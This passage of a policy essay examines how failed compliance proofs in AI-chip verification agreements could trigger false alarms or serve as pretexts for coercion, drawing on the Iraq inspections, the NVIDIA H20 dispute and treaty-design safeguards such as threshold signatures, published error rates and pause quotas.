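The number of false alarms makes this dangerous. The fleet of 100,000 chips in the earlier example had 36 false alarms a year. If each one set off a cyberattack, operators that had done nothing wrong would be attacked 36 times a year. Human reviewers who caught 99% of the false alarms would still let one through about every three years. An attack should therefore never follow from one kind of proof alone, even after human review.

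A person who has to decide in seconds isn't much of a safeguard either. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the aircraft did not send the signal that would have marked it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired on an aircraft whose proof of identity was missing, probably because of a benign fault.

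Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement might rule out an automatic cyberattack launched by an AI system. It probably would not cover a licence that expires or a simple program that cuts the power, since neither needs AI and the parties may not regard them as military.

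Some automatic responses give people more time to decide. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. A safety rule at a Chicago exchange then stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon recovered most of their losses. The halt did not depend on identifying who had caused the fall, and a mistaken halt would have cost traders very little.

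An AI agreement could automate such steps. Within seconds of a failed proof, software could preserve the logs, limit the suspect cluster's connections and notify both governments. If the cause was a bad reference file, an engineer could lift the limits the same afternoon.

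## How can an unclear failure become a pretext for coercion?

In the example of the Chinese firmware bug, both governments wanted to know what had gone wrong. A government that already wanted to slow its rival's AI industry might prefer not to find out. A failed proof would give it a technical reason to cut off chip supplies, or to shut down or attack a data centre, and it would not have to fake the failure. A regulator that disliked a particular company could use a failure in the same way to withhold a licence.

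The earlier comparison of attacking and waiting treated a mistaken attack as a loss, C. Suppose the attacker also gains B from weakening the rival, guilty or not. Waiting is then better only if

p × q × H < (1 − p) × (C − B)

As before, p is the probability of a violation, q the chance that it finishes before the diagnosis, and H the harm it would do. With p at 16%, q at 9% and H twenty times as large as C, a leader with nothing to gain from the rival's loss would wait. A leader would attack if the value they place on that loss, B, were more than about two-thirds of C. If B is larger than C, the leader attacks however small p is, and more accurate proofs make no difference. The remaining options are to make a wrongful attack worse for the leader or to make it harder to produce a failure that can serve as a pretext.

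An accuser's motives are hard to observe, but its conduct offers some clues. An accuser that wants the truth can say in advance which result would clear the suspect, and it trusts the suspect more when a test finds no violation. One looking for a pretext tends to answer each explanation with a new demand. A frightened government may do that too, so the clues are not conclusive.

### Five points of control

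Whoever runs a system of compliance proofs can cause some failures and decide which ones other people hear about.

| Point of control | Who has it for NVIDIA's chips today | How a party could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting reference values | NVIDIA | Withdraw the values for a firmware version that mainly the rival uses |
| Holding signing keys | NVIDIA, apart from the key inside each chip | Revoke the certificates of sound chips |
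| Issuing updates | NVIDIA | Hold back the fix for a known bug |
| Seeing the raw data | The operator and whoever runs the checking service | Keep back a log entry that points to a fault |
| Announcing results | Nobody, because no agreement exists | Publish the rival's failures and not one's own |

A Chinese operator could worry about the first three rows even without suspecting NVIDIA of malice, because an order from Washington would be enough. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar imbalance, because it guarantees only the United States and China access to everything the technical body collects. An Indian company accused by either country might have to ask that country for the evidence that would clear it.

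One side can make a rival look guilty without tampering, by choosing which failures to announce. Suppose two rivals run 50,000 chips each, and each has 18 innocent failures in a year. If one controls the announcements and publishes only the other's failures, outsiders will see 18 failures by its rival and none by it. If both sides' chips are equally reliable, the chance of all 18 falling on that rival's side is one in 262,144 (1/2¹⁸). The public would reasonably suspect the rival of cheating, even though every published failure happened and was innocent.

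### Iraq's missing bombs

The best-documented case of governments acting on unexplained discrepancies is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors worked there until December 1998 and destroyed large quantities of weapons, but Iraq's declarations never fully accounted for the rest. Iraq said it had destroyed these itself in 1991 but had little evidence of this.

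Inspections resumed in November 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade Iraq. Hans Blix led the UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003) described several gaps. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had also left 650 kg of bacterial growth medium out of its latest declaration, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Someone had renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate.

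The Council's resolutions required Iraq to explain such gaps, and Blix criticised it for not doing so. But he refused to presume either that forbidden weapons existed or that they did not. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said of the missing 1,000 tonnes in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. By then his inspectors had visited more than 300 sites and found only a small number of empty chemical munitions.

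The inspectors did settle one question quickly. Iraq's missiles were not allowed to fly further than 150 km, and its Al Samoud 2 had reached 183 km in a test. Experts from several countries met for two days and agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit. By March 7, Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under supervision. This question was easier to settle because the limit was a number and Iraq had supplied the data to check it. The question of the missing chemicals was much harder, because Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure what Iraq had poured into the ground years earlier.

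Also in March, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Blix estimated in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that the main remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

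Governments drew opposite conclusions from the same gaps. American officials had seized on Blix's January report to support their case, according to RFE/RL (2003). The United Nations recorded that at the March 7 meeting some Council members asked for more time, while others insisted that Iraq was disarming only because it faced an imminent attack. The inspectors left on March 18. On March 19 the war began, and Blix presented the Council with his plan for the remaining work. The Council "naturally took no decision", he said in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*.

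After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made more (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). After an inspection in June 1991 alarmed Iraq's leaders, an official ordered a scientist to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Iraq had probably told the truth about the main point, but by destroying the weapons in secret it also destroyed the best proof. An operator that quietly wiped a forbidden program from its chips would later have the same difficulty.

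Some questions remain open because the team relied heavily on the scientist's account and fully examined less than a quarter of one percent of more than 10,000 weapons caches. It could not establish what had happened to 550 shells of mustard agent. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had eventually found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, all made before 1991. Iraq had also lied about the nerve agent VX, claiming that it had never put VX into weapons although it had dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988. The inspectors' suspicion about VX was therefore correct, but it concerned the 1980s and was little evidence of what Iraq possessed in 2003.

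### Misjudgement or pretext?

One reading is that the American government made an honest mistake. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, found that analysts started from the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq was probably hiding weapons because it had hidden them before. The hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". The analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. They also relied on a source, code-named Curveball, who made up his reports of mobile biological weapons plants. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts.

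A belief held this way can't change. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that a round of inspections has a 60% chance of finding them if they exist. After one round finds nothing, the analyst should be 78% sure, and after a second independent round finds nothing, 59%. An analyst who attributes each empty site to better hiding will still be 90% sure.

The other reading is that leaders had already decided on war and used the gaps to justify it. The historian John Prados argued for a version of this in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence available at the time. Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, summarised the results:

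- The intelligence supported many general statements, including that Iraq possessed forbidden weapons.
- On some subjects, such as weapons production, officials had sounded more certain than the analysts.
- The intelligence did not support the claim that Iraq had underground weapons plants that ordinary air strikes could not reach.
- It contradicted the suggestion that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States.

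The committee also noted that a government can declassify the intelligence that helps its case and keep the rest secret. It approved the report by 10 votes to 5. Dissenting Republicans accused the Democrats of having themselves "cherry-picked information" and quoted leading Democrats who had described the threat in similar terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

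The two readings are compatible, because the commission examined the analysts' work and the committee examined what politicians did with it. Most officials probably believed that Iraq had weapons. But the intelligence estimate behind the case for war dated from October 2002, before the inspectors returned, and according to Crail's sources neither the agencies nor the administration reassessed it afterwards. Inspectors had carried out more than 760 inspections by the end of February. A government whose decision depended on whether the weapons existed would have had a strong reason to reassess the estimate.

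Saddam Hussein contributed to the confusion. According to the chief American investigator, he wanted the world to believe that he had more weapons than he did (PBS, 2004). An AI operator might have similar reasons to seem more advanced than it is, and so might not want to clear up a rumour about a secret project.

### The H20 dispute

In Iraq the grievance was missing evidence, but in a 2025 dispute between China and NVIDIA it was the prospect of technology that would produce evidence. NVIDIA had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American export rules for China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and reversed the decision in July. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May.

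On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), mentioned the lawmakers' call for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any back door that would give someone "a remote way to access or control them", CTV News reported. A summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

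It still had commercial consequences. On August 5, NVIDIA's chief security officer publicly repeated the denial and argued that chips should never have built-in kill switches, a position that also put the company at odds with some American lawmakers. Within weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies not to buy the H20 and that NVIDIA had told suppliers to stop work on it.

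China had a real reason for concern. A chip that a foreign government could switch off would be a serious weakness in a hospital or a power company. Hoefer, arguing against the same American proposals, warned that tracking functions would expose chips to manipulation and targeted attacks. But the summons was also convenient for China, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) pointed out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. The public record does not show which motive mattered more. NVIDIA was in much the same position as Iraq. It could not prove that something did not exist, at least not without opening its designs to the regulator.

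The dispute is a warning for anyone who wants to add verification features to chips already on the market. If one government requires them unilaterally, another can describe them as sabotage equipment and will be partly right, because a licence that stops a smuggled chip could also stop a lawful one. Baker and colleagues note that network taps and sensors could also hide functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source devices, and that the prover scan each device and take apart a random sample. NVIDIA would find it much harder to offer that for a whole AI chip.

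### What the draft agreement allows

Scher and colleagues want to prevent such abuse, but their draft also permits the use of force. Any party may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, even against a country that never joined. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies.

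The draft does not define credible evidence, and the attacker alone decides what qualifies. A suspect on the Executive Council can veto an inspection, but a strike requires nobody's approval. A government denied an inspection of a silent data centre could therefore cite the veto as evidence and bomb the building. A failed proof should not count as credible evidence by itself, and stating this in the draft would make it safer.

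The first of three clauses meant to prevent abuse forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. It does not mention commercial or technological advantage, which a rival in an AI race would be most likely to want. A general limit to "preventing ASI development or deployment" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) may rule out actions taken for such advantage, but an attacker would always claim to be acting within that limit.

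The second clause requires the attacker to publicly state its purpose, its targets, and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits. That would make it harder for the attacker to expand its aims later. But the attacker does not have to publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check whether the alarm was real.

Under the third clause, the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

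Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, so it is better to specify in the treaty when they may use force. They have a point, since a treaty with no provisions on force would not ban pretexts for using it or require states to explain why they did.

### Does a review after a strike restrain anyone?

A review might restrain a small country, which could lose its chips, but hardly the United States or China, because each could veto a finding against itself. The other parties also promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the requirements. If the Council can't agree on whether a strike on a data centre met them, the country that was hit has to decide for itself, probably soon after the strike.

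Past reviews have had little effect on determined states. In 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Israel paid none, and in 2007 it bombed a reactor in Syria.

A 1998 case is closer to a failed proof because it depended on one disputed technical result. American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after the CIA obtained a soil sample that reportedly contained a chemical used to make VX. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council sent none. The factory's owner denied any connection with weapons and sued for compensation. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that judges could not review the decision to strike.

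A leader who expects a review may still prepare a better case, and allies may refuse to help with a weak one, but this pressure works mainly before the strike. It would help more if an agreement required the attacker to deposit its evidence with the technical body before acting, even if only an hour before, so that it could not improve the evidence afterwards. Depositing a hash of the evidence would be enough to prove later what the attacker had known, without revealing the plan.

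### Fixed thresholds and published rates

The Al Samoud dispute shows how much a threshold fixed beforehand can help. The parties should also agree in advance on what would close a case. Blix's team prepared a document listing what Iraq could do to resolve each group of open issues, but it was ready only in March 2003. For an attestation mismatch, such a list might include preserved logs, a test of the same firmware on a spare chip and a clean re-run of recent work.

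A fixed threshold offers no protection against a party that controls the reference values, which could simply withdraw the approved values for its rival's firmware. An agreement could require 90 days' notice before any approved value expires. This rule would need an exception for urgent security flaws. Because an opportunist would try to use the exception, both sides should have to agree that a flaw is urgent.

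Publishing false alarm rates is probably the easiest safeguard. If everyone knows that a fleet of 100,000 chips has 36 innocent failures a year, a government can't present the 37th as extraordinary. The figures should cover every party, including the accuser, and a body that neither side controls should release them on a fixed schedule. This would prevent the one-sided record of 18 failures for one party and none for the other. It would not restrain a government that also claims to have secret intelligence, as the American government did in 2003.

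### Who has to sign

Under joint control of keys, no single party can sign an order. In a threshold signature scheme, several parties hold shares of one key, and a valid signature requires a minimum number of them, such as three out of five. If chips run until they receive a signed order to stop, joint control protects the operator, because one hostile party can't issue the order. But if chips need a signed licence to keep running, joint control can leave the operator vulnerable. When both the United States and China must sign every licence, either can shut down the other's chips by not signing.

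Baker and colleagues describe a way around this in which a few of the prover's own chips would approve the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know about every licensed chip but could not switch any off. Sabotage of the approving chips could still cut off the licences, so the prover would keep spares in secure places. The drawback is that a violator could keep licensing its own chips while the verifier watched.

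For enforcement, Baker and colleagues mention a requirement that several parties approve. Suppose each party that votes would wrongly approve an unjustified shutdown 10% of the time and wrongly reject a justified one 20% of the time. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Approval needed | Unjustified shutdown goes ahead | Justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 party deciding alone | 10% | 20% |
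| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three of five votes lowers both error rates compared with letting one party decide, while requiring unanimity makes enforcement very unlikely. But states do not vote independently. If two of the five always support the accuser and two always support the suspect, the fifth decides alone, and the error rates return to 10% and 20%. The reliability of a joint vote therefore depends on the members that belong to neither side, and the two-member Council in the draft has none.

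### Panels and compensation

An independent technical panel can supply the neutral judgement that a vote lacks. The panel on the Al Samoud missile found against Iraq, and the IAEA's centrifuge specialists found in Iraq's favour on the aluminium tubes. Both explained their reasons, and both appear to have been right. A panel needs the raw data and members whom neither side can dismiss. The draft's technical body would not qualify, because the Council appoints its head and can recall that person at any time.

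Even a good panel cannot stop a government that ignores it. The inspectors' findings probably made it harder for the United States to win the UN Security Council's support for invading Iraq, but the United States invaded without a new resolution.

Compensation for wrongful action would help innocent operators, but it may not deter an opportunist. In the earlier example, pausing 10,000 H100s for three days cost about $2 million, which a government might willingly pay to delay a rival's model. The cost would burden honest verifiers more. If 84% of pauses hit innocent operators, a verifier that had to pay for each mistake would lose about $1.7 million per pause on average and might stop reporting real alarms. A common fund could pay for honest mistakes, while an accuser that withheld data or broke the agreed procedure would pay several times the damage. The Horizon case, where the accuser withheld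 evidence of bugs, suggests that withholding data deserves the heavier penalty.

### Could a violator use the safeguards to stall?

Every safeguard also gives a guilty party something to dispute. The party could question the threshold, object to the panel's members and ask its allies to vote no. If clarification takes five days, the panel two and the vote three, the process lasts ten days, while 10,000 H100s could train a model like gpt-oss-120B in six.

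Iraq also supports the worry that a suspect has less reason to cooperate if it knows that nothing can happen until everyone agrees. Blix reported that inspectors had far fewer problems with access than in the 1990s, and thought this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure".

The delay matters less if the strictest safeguards apply only to irreversible actions. One party could then order the logs preserved or a cluster paused for 72 hours on its own, but would need others' approval to extend the pause and much wider approval for a strike. A quota on these pauses would limit abuse. With five a year, a hostile government could stop a given cluster for at most 15 days, or 4% of the year.

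An accusing government could still save its pauses for the last weeks of a rival's most important training run. A possible remedy is to make the accuser pause an equal number of its own chips for the same three days. A government that feared a dangerous model would probably accept that, while one that only wanted to get ahead would gain little. Nobody has tested such a rule, and it would be useless against an accuser with few chips of its own.
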